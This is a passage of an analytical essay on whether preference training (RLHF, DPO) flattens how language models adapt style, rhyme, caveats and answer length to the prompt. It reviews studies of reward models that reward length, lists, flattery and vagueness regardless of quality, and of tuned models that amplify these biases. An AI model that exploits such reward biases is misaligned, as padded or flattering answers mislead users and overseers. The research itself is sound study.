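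Genres can also move further apart. In completion mode, GPT-3.5 simply continues a text, and its fiction already lay at the far end of the first two scales from informational writing. The chat version's fiction lay further out still, while its press and academic writing stayed roughly where they were. Milička and colleagues treat this as a comparison of a base model with a tuned one, but they note elsewhere that the completion version had also been through RLHF. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two modes than about preference fine-tuning.

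The plots for Llama 3.1 do show some flattening. Many of the tuned model's texts followed the base model's scores, but some clustered around −30 on the first scale, far towards the informational end, and around 7.5 on the persuasion scale. Among those texts, changes in the original passage had almost no effect on the output, so the slope was close to zero.

Milička and colleagues say that the tuned model "failed completely" on these texts, but that description doesn't explain what went wrong. A refusal or a broken continuation would score much the same whatever the genre of the original. Such failures are common in this kind of test. Reinhart and colleagues had to discard nearly a third of their 12,000 texts because at least one of their six models refused or gave an unusable answer. The two Llama versions also had different prompts. The base model continued the passage without instructions,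 while the tuned model was told to match its style and write at least five thousand words. The crowding may therefore reflect a failure to do the task more than a loss of the ability to write in different registers.

Pretraining matters as well. In Czech, where models have far less text to learn from, every model differed much more from human style than the best ones did in English. Milička and colleagues found no base model that worked properly in Czech, so they could not isolate the effect of tuning there.

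### Whitman in rhyming stanzas

Poetry offers a simpler measure, because rhyme is easy to check. Walt Whitman wrote mostly unrhymed verse without regular four-line stanzas. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for poems in his style, and most came back in rhyming four-line stanzas. Pointing this out and asking for something else usually didn't help. When the prompt for GPT-4 included 17 of Whitman's poems, only about a quarter of its 300 poems avoided the rhymed pattern.

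GPT-4 could recite five of ten requested Whitman poems almost word for word, but an older GPT-3 model that Sawicki and colleagues had fine-tuned on his poems imitated him much better. The preference-tuned models had evidently seen Whitman's style but did not use it when asked.

Other formal features did change with the request. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) examined 5,760 poems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 24 forms and styles. The typical sonnet had 14 lines, the typical villanelle 19 and the typical sestina 39, as convention requires. But about 60% of GPT-4's stanzas had four lines, compared with 17% in a large collection of human poems, and rhyme appeared in styles that don't call for it. GPT-4 once wrote five rhyming quatrains when asked for a limerick, which has five lines. The same model can thus adjust a poem's length closely to the request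 while adjusting its rhyme much less.

The most direct test of how much a model's writing differs between genres is in Heuser's *Cultural Collapse* (2025). More than 80% of the sampled poems from before the late nineteenth century rhyme, compared with 4% of those by postwar poets. Heuser gave models the first five lines of historical poems, asked them to complete the rest, and removed completions that the models seemed to have memorised. For postwar poems, the base version of Llama 3.1 rhymed about 10% of the time and the tuned version about 60%. The tuned version rhymed more for every period, but the difference was especially large for twentieth-century verse, where rhyme was least appropriate. Measured in percentages, tuning therefore flattened the differences in rhyme between periods.

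Saturation could explain part of this. Going from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds of rhyming by 13.5. If the base model rhymed 70% of the time on older poems, the same multiplier would raise that to 97%, and the gap between old and new poems would shrink from 60 percentage points to 37. Training could therefore have raised the odds of rhyming equally for both and still narrowed the gap. Either way, a reader who wants a modern poem is more likely to get an unwanted rhyme.

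Heuser also checked whether the models had trained on too much rhyming verse. Poems he found in training data were no more likely to rhyme than poems he did not find there, so pretraining data is an unlikely explanation.

### Do newer models still rhyme?

Heuser's other experiment covered nine models and 15,018 poems. With no instruction about rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed. With prompts that ruled it out, such as "Write a poem in free verse", 53% did. The rate was 88% for Gemini Pro, 50% for the Claude models, 36% for the ChatGPT models and 25% for Llama 3.1. When tuned Llama 3.1 continued postwar poems, 60% of the poems rhymed. An explicit request therefore changed the output more than an example of the style did, as with the dialects that Kou and colleagues studied.

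Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, asked 30 models for poems in seven traditional forms and found that the problem was now limited to weaker models. Some of these wrote ballads in the common ABAB rhyme scheme even when the prompt specified ABCB. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.26 out of 5 for following the form. That score is generous, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, and a rule-based check put its accuracy at only 50%. All seven forms have fixed patterns, so the test doesn't show whether a model will leave out rhyme when the style requires it.

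Informal evidence suggests that leading models are now less likely to default to rhyme. When the poet and columnist Katha Pollitt asked ChatGPT for a poem in her style, she got what she called a greeting-card jingle. About a year later, the same request produced free verse, as she recounts in *AI Is Incapable of Poetry*. The lines she quotes from Claude and Grok have no regular rhyme scheme either. She found the same weariness in all the poems, including those about daffodils and the death of Genghis Khan. The poems in her style by ChatGPT and Claude both shift to a view of the street with a line beginning "Outside, the". These few examples can't establish a new default, but they suggest that counting rhymes may now miss the ways in which the poems are alike.

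## Why would preference training push the same way on every prompt?

Heuser's rhyme figures are consistent with training that multiplied the odds of rhyming by the same factor for old and modern poems. In theory, RLHF produces this pattern if the reward model adds the same bonus for a feature on every prompt. Studies that tested whether real reward models do this seem at first to contradict each other.

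### The model that RLHF aims for

RLHF looks for the model that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π stands for the tuned model's probabilities, and π_ref for those of the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between them is zero only when they agree, and β is the weight of this penalty. (This β has nothing to do with the slope β of the fitted line earlier.)

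For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y|x)·[r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β·log(exp(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the sum becomes

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities π\* add up to one. Training can't change the first term. The second term is never above zero and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula, which they took from earlier work, so in theory DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model.

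Because of the exponential, small differences in reward greatly change the odds between answers. With β at 0.1, a common setting, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt has no effect, because Z(x) cancels them. The tuned model therefore depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, even if the reward model scores all answers to one prompt far above all answers to another.

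Real training need not reach π\*. Kirk and colleagues' heavier penalty reduced variety, where the formula predicts that it should preserve more.

### A fixed bonus for one feature

The reward has a part that depends on the answer alone and a part that depends on how well the answer fits the prompt. Correct spelling belongs mostly to the answer alone, while staying on topic is a matter of fit. Suppose the reward model gives s extra points to any answer that ends with a caveat. Adding up the probabilities π\* of all answers with a caveat, and of all answers without one, gives the tuned model's log-odds of writing a caveat:

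log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + s/β + g(x)

The term g(x) covers everything else in the reward. It is positive on prompts where answers with a caveat otherwise score better than answers without one, and negative where they score worse. If g(x) is zero, training multiplies the odds of a caveat by exp(s/β) on every prompt. This adds s/β to the log-odds each time, so the differences in log-odds between prompts don't change.

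Differences between prompts can nearly disappear when expressed as probabilities. For example, a model might add a caveat with probability 0.2 on a question about a capital city and 0.8 on one about drug doses, which correspond to log-odds of −1.39 and +1.39.

| Added to both log-odds | Capital city | Drug doses | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 60 | 2.77 |
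| 1 | 0.405 | 0.916 | 51 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.967 | 32 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 2.5 | 2.77 |

With β at 0.1, a bonus of half a point is enough to produce the probabilities in the last row. A user of that model would see a caveat in almost every answer and would reasonably say that the model ignores the question. A tester who drew 20 answers to each of the two prompts would, more often than not, find a caveat in all 40. But the model still omits the caveat about 16 times as often on the capital city prompt, at 26 times in a thousand compared with fewer than two on the other prompt. A reward model that deducts points for hedging would similarly push both probabilities of a caveat towards zero.

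This saturation hides the model's information about the prompt without erasing it. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can still recover the difference between prompts, and a push in the opposite direction would make it visible again. Kou and colleagues' tuned model is consistent with this, since it wrote dialect on request but hardly ever by default. To erase the information, training would have to shrink the gap in log-odds between prompts. A fixed bonus can't do this, because g(x) would have to be larger on the prompts where the feature was originally less likely.

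### From a mild preference to near-certainty

Half a point of reward doesn't require a strong preference among the people who rate the answers. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If raters choose the answer with a caveat 62% of the time, other things being equal, the formula scores that answer half a point higher. At β = 0.1, this small preference is enough to produce the last row of the table.

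*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for two competing answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimal model gives it a probability proportional to π_ref·p^(1/β). When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the reference model gives both the same probability, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

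Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use, and conclude that the optimal model would almost always use the same one. Whether it would depends on β and on how uneven the initial split is. An exact tie stays a tie, and a 55/45 split becomes 88/12 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the lowest value in the range they report being used in practice, the same split becomes nearly 100/0.

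They blame the KL penalty because it controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model, which a developer might want to set separately. Their alternative gives each its own weight. With the weight on variety set to 1, the model reproduces the raters' 80/20 split, provided the reference model gives both answers equal probability. An intermediate setting worked best in their experiments, and they suggest noise in the data as a reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in that data. Much of this disagreement was probably random, and giving the majority extra weight helps correct for that.

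*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is closer to Slocum and colleagues' position. It argues that when the penalty is weak, the objective itself specifies a concentrated set of answers, so even perfect training would produce one. The formula for π\* supports both readings. The penalty does protect variety, since removing it altogether (β → 0) would concentrate the answers further, but it protects very little at the weights developers use.

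Amplifying majority preferences explains why answers to the same prompt become more alike, but it doesn't by itself explain why answers to different prompts do, and it can make them differ more. Suppose 60% of raters want a recipe written as a list, but only 40% want a list in a condolence letter. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that is neutral about lists, the tuned model would use a list in 98% of recipes and 2% of letters. Training would widen the gap from 20 percentage points to about 97. If instead 80% want lists in recipes and 60% want them in travel advice, the tuned model would nearly always use lists for both, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to less than two.

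Preference training makes behaviour vary less across prompts, measured in percentages, when the reward favours the same feature on prompts that need it to different degrees. If the reward instead favours a feature on some prompts and penalises it on others, training makes the model more responsive to the prompt. The outcome depends on how much the prompt changes which responses reward models score highly.

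### Evidence that reward models neglect the prompt

Reward model training does little to make the model use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that nearly every pair of answers in a preference dataset appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can learn to rank these pairs correctly from the answers alone.

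In one test of a reward model built on Llama 3, each prompt was swapped for others from the same dataset, and the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers was recomputed. On average the difference stayed close to its original value. If two answers about boiling eggs were paired with a question about tax, for example, the model would tend to favour the same one as before, even though neither answered the question. The model had trained on these datasets and may have memorised the preferred answers, so the result could overstate how little the prompt matters when the model scores new answers.

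Mao and colleagues also measure the part of the reward that depends on the answers alone. For a given pair of answers, they take the difference in score under each prompt that could have produced the pair. They then find the number that, when subtracted from every difference, makes the reward model's preference average exactly 50% over those prompts. That number is the answer-only preference, and the rest of the difference depends on the prompt. They then trained the reward model first on pairs with a small answer-only preference, which improved both the reward model's accuracy and the models trained with it.

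*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder test on mathematics problems. The team sampled 32 solutions to each problem, scored them with a reward model, then deleted the problem and scored them again. The scores changed less than when the team deleted half of each solution. Deleting the problem also made the reward model only slightly worse at picking correct solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, a model answered 64.4% of problems correctly without any selection. Picking the best of 16 solutions by reward raised that to 66.5% when the reward model was given the problem and to 66.1% when it wasn't.

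However, these reward models estimate whether a solution is correct, not whether people would like it. A worked solution also repeats most of the problem, including its numbers, so deleting the problem may remove little information. Two further tests support this explanation. Pairing solutions with the wrong problems changed the scores more than deleting the problems did, and replacing the numbers in the problems changed them most. Neither change would have affected the scores if they didn't depend on the problem. The results suggest that Xu and colleagues' reward models detected inconsistencies between problem and solution, and that deleting the problem left none to detect.

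The better evidence on preference reward models concerns surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several that can raise an answer's score regardless of its quality, including extra paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five such features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o write two answers that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

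On average, the amount of a feature in a response correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human choice. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly preferred it too, and the choices differed only about 15% of the time. Most of these queries were one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots, and a list often suits such questions.

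These are averages over queries, so they mostly show a shift in the reward and are weaker evidence of whether the reward varies with the prompt. The 89.5% for lists does suggest a bonus in the same direction on almost every query. For length the figure was 60.1%, so the shorter answer won in about two cases out of five. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report whether those were the queries that called for a short answer.

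The bias seems to come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. If a reward model turned that preference into a fixed bonus for lists, RLHF at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600 on every prompt. That is an upper estimate, since answers with lists may have been better in other ways too. To counter the bias, the team added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

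### Evidence that they respond to it strongly

The wrong-prompt test in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's *Poolwise* (2026), however, suggests that reward models' scores depend on the prompt. *Poolwise* rescored answers that people had rated for helpfulness, pairing each with four other prompts picked at random. For five of the six main reward models, the average score fell by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations. For the sixth, from the Tulu 3 project, it fell by only 1.1. Even that model scored the answer higher with its original prompt than with any of the four wrong ones 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

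The match between an answer and its own prompt had by far the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times the effect of which answer the model was scoring.

A reward model could pass this test by matching vocabulary, since an answer about eggs shares few words with a question about tax. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists word overlap between prompt and answer as one reward model bias. To make the test harder, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write prompts on a related task that asked for something else. The drop was then between 1.8 and 2.6 standard deviations for the five sensitive models, so they were probably responding to more than the topic. For Tulu 3 it was again 1.1. Removing the special marker at the end of each answer shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3 standard deviations for most of the models that use one.

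### How both can be true

Mao and colleagues measured the difference between two answers' scores, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the level of a single answer's score. The level can change while the difference stays the same. For example, an answer about boiling eggs might score 2.0 as a list and 1.5 as prose, while the same two texts score −1.0 and −1.5 under the question about tax. The three-point drop in each score shows that the reward model detects the mismatch, but the list still scores half a point higher than the prose.

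RLHF and DPO use only the half point. In the formula for π\*, anything that raises or lowers the rewards of all the candidate answers to a prompt by the same amount cancels out. In training, the candidates come from a model that already writes about eggs when asked about eggs, so nearly all of them earn the points for being on topic. They still differ in accuracy, completeness and style. The large reward for relevance would matter if the model began to drift off topic, but on an ordinary prompt the ranking depends on these other qualities, and a fixed bonus for style can decide between answers that are otherwise equally good.

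This would explain how training could tie the content of Kirk and colleagues' summaries more closely to each post while making their style more uniform.

Neither test checks whether the reward for style changes with the prompt. Checking this requires prompts for which the same two answers should be ranked in opposite orders, such as a request for a quick reminder and a request for a full explanation of the same subject. *RMGAP* (2026) creates such cases by taking several answers to one request and having a language model write a new, realistic request for each, designed so that only that answer logically fits. The new requests are not allowed to name the style they need. A reward model that always favored one style would choose the same answer every time and be right for only one of the requests.

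### A shift that ranking losses hardly notice

A uniform push can build up inside the network even if the reward doesn't cause it, because it has almost no effect on the training loss. A language model computes the probabilities of the next word fragment from a list of numbers called the hidden state. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states before and after preference training and found that training had added nearly the same vector everywhere.

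They computed this shift separately for each of 900 rejected answers and measured the cosine between it and the average shift. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The median cosine was above 0.97 in each of six training runs. Preferred answers moved in much the same direction as rejected ones.

Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state adds a fixed amount to each word fragment's score before the model converts the scores to probabilities. The odds between any two fragments then change by the same factor at every position and on every prompt. The arithmetic is the same as for the caveat bonus, but applied to single fragments.

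Preference losses compare answers, so a change that raises or lowers the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers together hardly affects the loss. In four runs that ended badly, the shared shift alone lowered the average log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per fragment. The gap between them, which the loss measures, changed by less than 3.

In one of these runs, Llama 2 learned to rank responses to driving situations by how dangerous their consequences were. It put the best of four responses first in 99.5% of new cases, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" almost endlessly. Fourteen of 17 base models failed in a similar way, each repeating its own fragment or family of words.

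The team also reversed the damage by subtracting, during text generation, half of what the shared shift added to the fragment scores. The share of broken outputs on 60 new prompts fell from 100% to zero. The model could again continue text normally, so in this extreme case the shift had masked that ability rather than erased it. The repaired model still didn't give answers in the format the task required, which it had never learned.

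Most of these failures came from a loss that few developers would use in this form. It keeps widening the preferred answer's lead until it reaches about 42 units of log-probability per fragment. DPO spreads its margin over the whole answer and stops at about 0.3 per fragment. With DPO at its usual setting, the shared shift was about a sixth as long, no fragment dominated, and a separate reward model scored the tuned model's answers higher than the base model's on 68% of prompts. Tripling the training made the shift about three times as long, but still no fragment dominated, and the tuned model's answers scored higher almost as often, on 66% of prompts.

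A run with SimPO matched common practice more closely. SimPO is a relative of DPO that averages over fragments and needs no reference model. The run started from a public SFT model and used the settings that SimPO's developers recommend. No fragment came to dominate in this run either, but with three times the training, the shared shift more than doubled, and the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the SimPO model's answers higher than the SFT model's fell from 63% to 34%.

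Li, Javanmardi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on the preferred driving responses alone, with no ranking. This supervised run also produced a shared shift, about 60% as long as in the run that collapsed, with a cosine of 0.99 between preferred and rejected answers. It didn't raise any fragment's score by much, and the model did not collapse. A shift common to all prompts therefore doesn't prove that preference training caused it, since supervised training on answers in a single format can also produce one. The ranking loss affects how large the shift grows and which words it makes more likely.

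## Does answer length still fit the question?

Length is the easiest of these style features to study, because a program can count the words in an answer. The bonus for length is also the best documented, from the preference data through the reward model to the finished answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on Llama 7B in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared answers to questions that need a paragraph or so of explanation. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange and counted the answer with more upvotes as the better one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, one under a prompt designed to make it worse.

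RLHF made the answers longer in every setting. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared SFT and RLHF answers only within a group. They also reran RLHF, replacing the reward model with a formula based only on length. Language models, used in place of human raters, then compared the answers with those of the SFT model.

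| Setting | Average length in fragments, SFT → RLHF | Share of reward gain left at equal length | RLHF preferred to SFT | Length-only RLHF preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

In WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. Stack is a partial exception, probably because its SFT answers were already close to the experiment's length limit. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so the third column doesn't prove that the extra length was padding.

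The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length that stays the same for every prompt, such as 156 fragments in WebGPT. A model that fully maximised this reward would answer every WebGPT question in 156 fragments. The simulated raters still liked the length-only model about as much as the one trained with a real reward model. Its answers averaged only 118 fragments, and Singhal and colleagues don't report whether their lengths varied less from question to question. Even so, a win rate can evidently stay high under a reward that doesn't depend on what each question needs, at least when most of the questions need answers of similar length.

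The length-only model had learned something besides length. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text, averaging 141 fragments in WebGPT, but the raters preferred it to ordinary SFT answers only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

Some benchmarks now correct for length, including AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for length raised their agreement with human votes on a public chatbot comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment stops a model from winning just by writing more, but it doesn't test whether the model gives long answers to the questions that need them.

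### From a slight preference to a strong bias

The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The correlations in the other two settings were 0.55 and 0.67, so the reward model was most biased towards length in the setting where the data favoured it least.

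To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues recorded throughout training the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the reward model had learned little from them. When it ranked a pair confidently, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes, people had preferred the shorter one. Length is a simple pattern that predicts people's preferences correctly slightly more than half the time, and the features that make one explanation better than another are much harder to learn.

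RLHF then amplifies the bias toward longer answers, just as it would amplify a small bonus for caveats. A 55.7% win rate for the longer answer corresponds to a reward lead of 0.23 points. With the KL weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal model's odds of giving the longer answer rise about 300-fold, though real training stops well short of that.

Training with DPO on the same data can produce the same bias. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's updates favour longer answers if the preferred answers are systematically longer. DPO compares log-probabilities summed over all the tokens in an answer. SimPO uses the average per token instead, which is meant to prevent this bias.

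Removing the length imbalance from the preference data helped in only one setting. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. In Stack, the retrained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and the simulated raters preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. In WebGPT, the new reward model was barely better than guessing. In RLCD, the new reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with answer length.

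### When a length bonus weakens the link to need

A model can give longer answers on average and still have a slope of 1, like the earlier model whose answers were all 300 words too long. Whether a length bonus also lowers the slope depends on how the bonus changes with length.

Suppose the reward model adds c points for every word, whatever the question. By the formula for the optimal model, training multiplies the probability of an answer with L words by exp(cL/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales. If the reference model's answer lengths for a question follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the tuned model's lengths follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a new mean:

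m + cσ²/β

Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.001 points per word, β is 0.1, and the answers to two questions average 200 and 600 words. If the standard deviation is 50 words for both, both averages rise by 25 words and the gap stays at 400. If the standard deviation is 100 words for the longer answers, their average rises by 100 words instead and the gap grows to 475. A fixed bonus per word therefore makes answers longer without weakening the link between an answer's length and the length its question needs, and may even strengthen it.

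The slope falls if the bonus for length stops growing once answers are long. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a bonus of roughly this shape in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, where they trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 fragments, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A reward like this pushes short answers to grow but leaves long ones about as they were, so a question that needs only one line would get a paragraph.

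This is a prediction from the shape of the curve. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how well answer length followed what each question needed. They also fitted the curve to answers pooled across many prompts. Training responds to the curve for a single prompt, which may look different.

In Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before RLHF, so the longest had little room to grow. This saturation would also narrow the differences between questions, even under a steady bonus.

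### Corrections that go too far

Several methods try to remove length bias from reward scores. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a large and a small reward model together so that the small one would absorb simple patterns such as length, then discarded the small one. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the trained reward model unchanged, estimates the bias from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* adds training pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content.

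Zhao and colleagues alternated between fitting their length curve and training the reward model to produce scores uncorrelated with it. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the comparisons in their data. Before the correction, their reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B matched people's choices in 81% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one did. After the correction, the figures were 74% and 66%, and overall accuracy barely changed. When they used the reward models to label pairs for DPO, the correction cut the trained model's average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised its win rate in a comparison adjusted for length.

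The fitted curve depends only on length, so it makes the same correction for a request for a date and a request for a tutorial. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer, and sometimes ask for one. The correction removes a push towards length that is shared across prompts, but it can't determine how long each answer should be. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem more directly by adding a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts how much weight length gets in the reward. The paper reports less unnecessary text and better answers overall. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the slope.

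Newer reward models generally have a smaller length bias, and sometimes it favours shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on school maths problems. Each problem had a short correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a correct solution padded to almost three times the length. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

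The oldest of the five, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite fault. Padding the correct solution made them more likely to choose the wrong one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A padded solution may deserve a lower score, since a school maths problem doesn't need 477 words, but it should still rank above a wrong solution.

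Fein and colleagues reduced both faults by removing a direction in the reward model's internal state that separates padded solutions from short ones. They also measured the correlation between score and length among 64 answers to the same prompt. The average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.10 before the correction and 0.04 after it. Even the uncorrected figure is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, though the two studies used different prompts and models.

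A reward model can also favour a short answer when the question calls for one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models whose score at each point in an answer predicts the final score. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", one of them scored "Rome" highest, above "It is Rome" and an answer that correctly added that Rome is known as the Eternal City. Another lowered its score when an answer to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers went on to an eleventh. These examples are hand-picked, and for the Italy question Nikulkov doesn't show the scores of an ordinary reward model, which might have ranked the answers the same way. The paper also doesn't include a matching question for which the longest answer should score highest.

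Whether preference training lengthens answers now depends on the method and the starting model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using a common form of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the average response on a benchmark of difficult chat requests doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a correction for length, the average was almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared twelve preference methods, each applied to an SFT model and to a fully post-trained model. Nine of the twelve shortened the answers of both models. With DPO, the SFT model's average fell from 1,254 to 921 tokens, while its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%.

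### Short on facts, long on "42"

These averages don't show which questions got the extra words. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, come closer to showing this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short answer is ideal. A prompt qualifies if it has one clear purpose and the team could agree on the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They trimmed each of these baseline replies until any further cut would have made it inadequate, and rewrote or dropped prompts they kept disagreeing about.

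The prompts fall into three groups:

- Sixty are vague or empty, such as "help", "ok", a row of dots or the number 42. The baseline is a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify.
- Another 126 ask for a single fact. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell".
- The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or a single command, and the baseline is that line.

An answer's score is the number of characters it runs beyond the baseline, or zero if it is no longer than the baseline. Borisov and colleagues don't count formatting marks or hidden reasoning. A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on the three groups of prompts. They tested 76 finished assistants, counting some models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The newest, such as GPT-5.2, date from late 2025.

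The table shows the median number of excess characters for selected models. The last row gives the midpoint of all 76 entries in each column.

| Model | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 620.5 | 164.5 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |
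| Middle of all 76 | 190 | 127 | 461 |

GPT-5 gave the shortest answers to factual questions, but it typically added more than 270 characters when the prompt was vague. Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. GPT-4o kept both kinds of answer short but surrounded single lines of code with explanation. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash replied with a survey of the number that covered molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

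The baselines are all short, so a model that always wrote at one fixed length would have about the same value in all three columns. For many models the values differ severalfold, which rules out a strictly uniform length. But the differences don't match how long an answer each prompt needs. A vague prompt and a factual one both need only a few words, yet GPT-5 wrote far more for one than for the other. In the line fitted earlier, this variation is part of the remainder, not the slope.

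Borisov and colleagues interpret the long replies to vague prompts as a sign of a general tendency to offer substantial help even when there is nothing to respond to. In one example that fits this reading, the prompt was just "1". DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning included the option of asking what the user meant, but settled on facts about the number because the model's instructions were to be helpful. Some of the extra length may still be useful, though the baseline counts all of it as waste. For example, a reply to "help" that lists a few likely problems could save the user a message.

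The results better support a weaker claim, that many assistants rarely answer below some minimum length. When asked for one line of code, the middle entry added 461 characters, or several sentences. A reward that favours lengthening short answers would produce this pattern. But preference training doesn't have to have this effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained with RLHF, had the best overall score and answered "Jupiter" when asked for the largest planet. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier (correlation 0.21).

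YapBench can't show whether the slope has fallen, because none of its prompts needs a long answer. A model that adds 400 characters to every answer would get the same score as one that adds them only to short answers, but only the second has a lower slope. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts where detail is useful.

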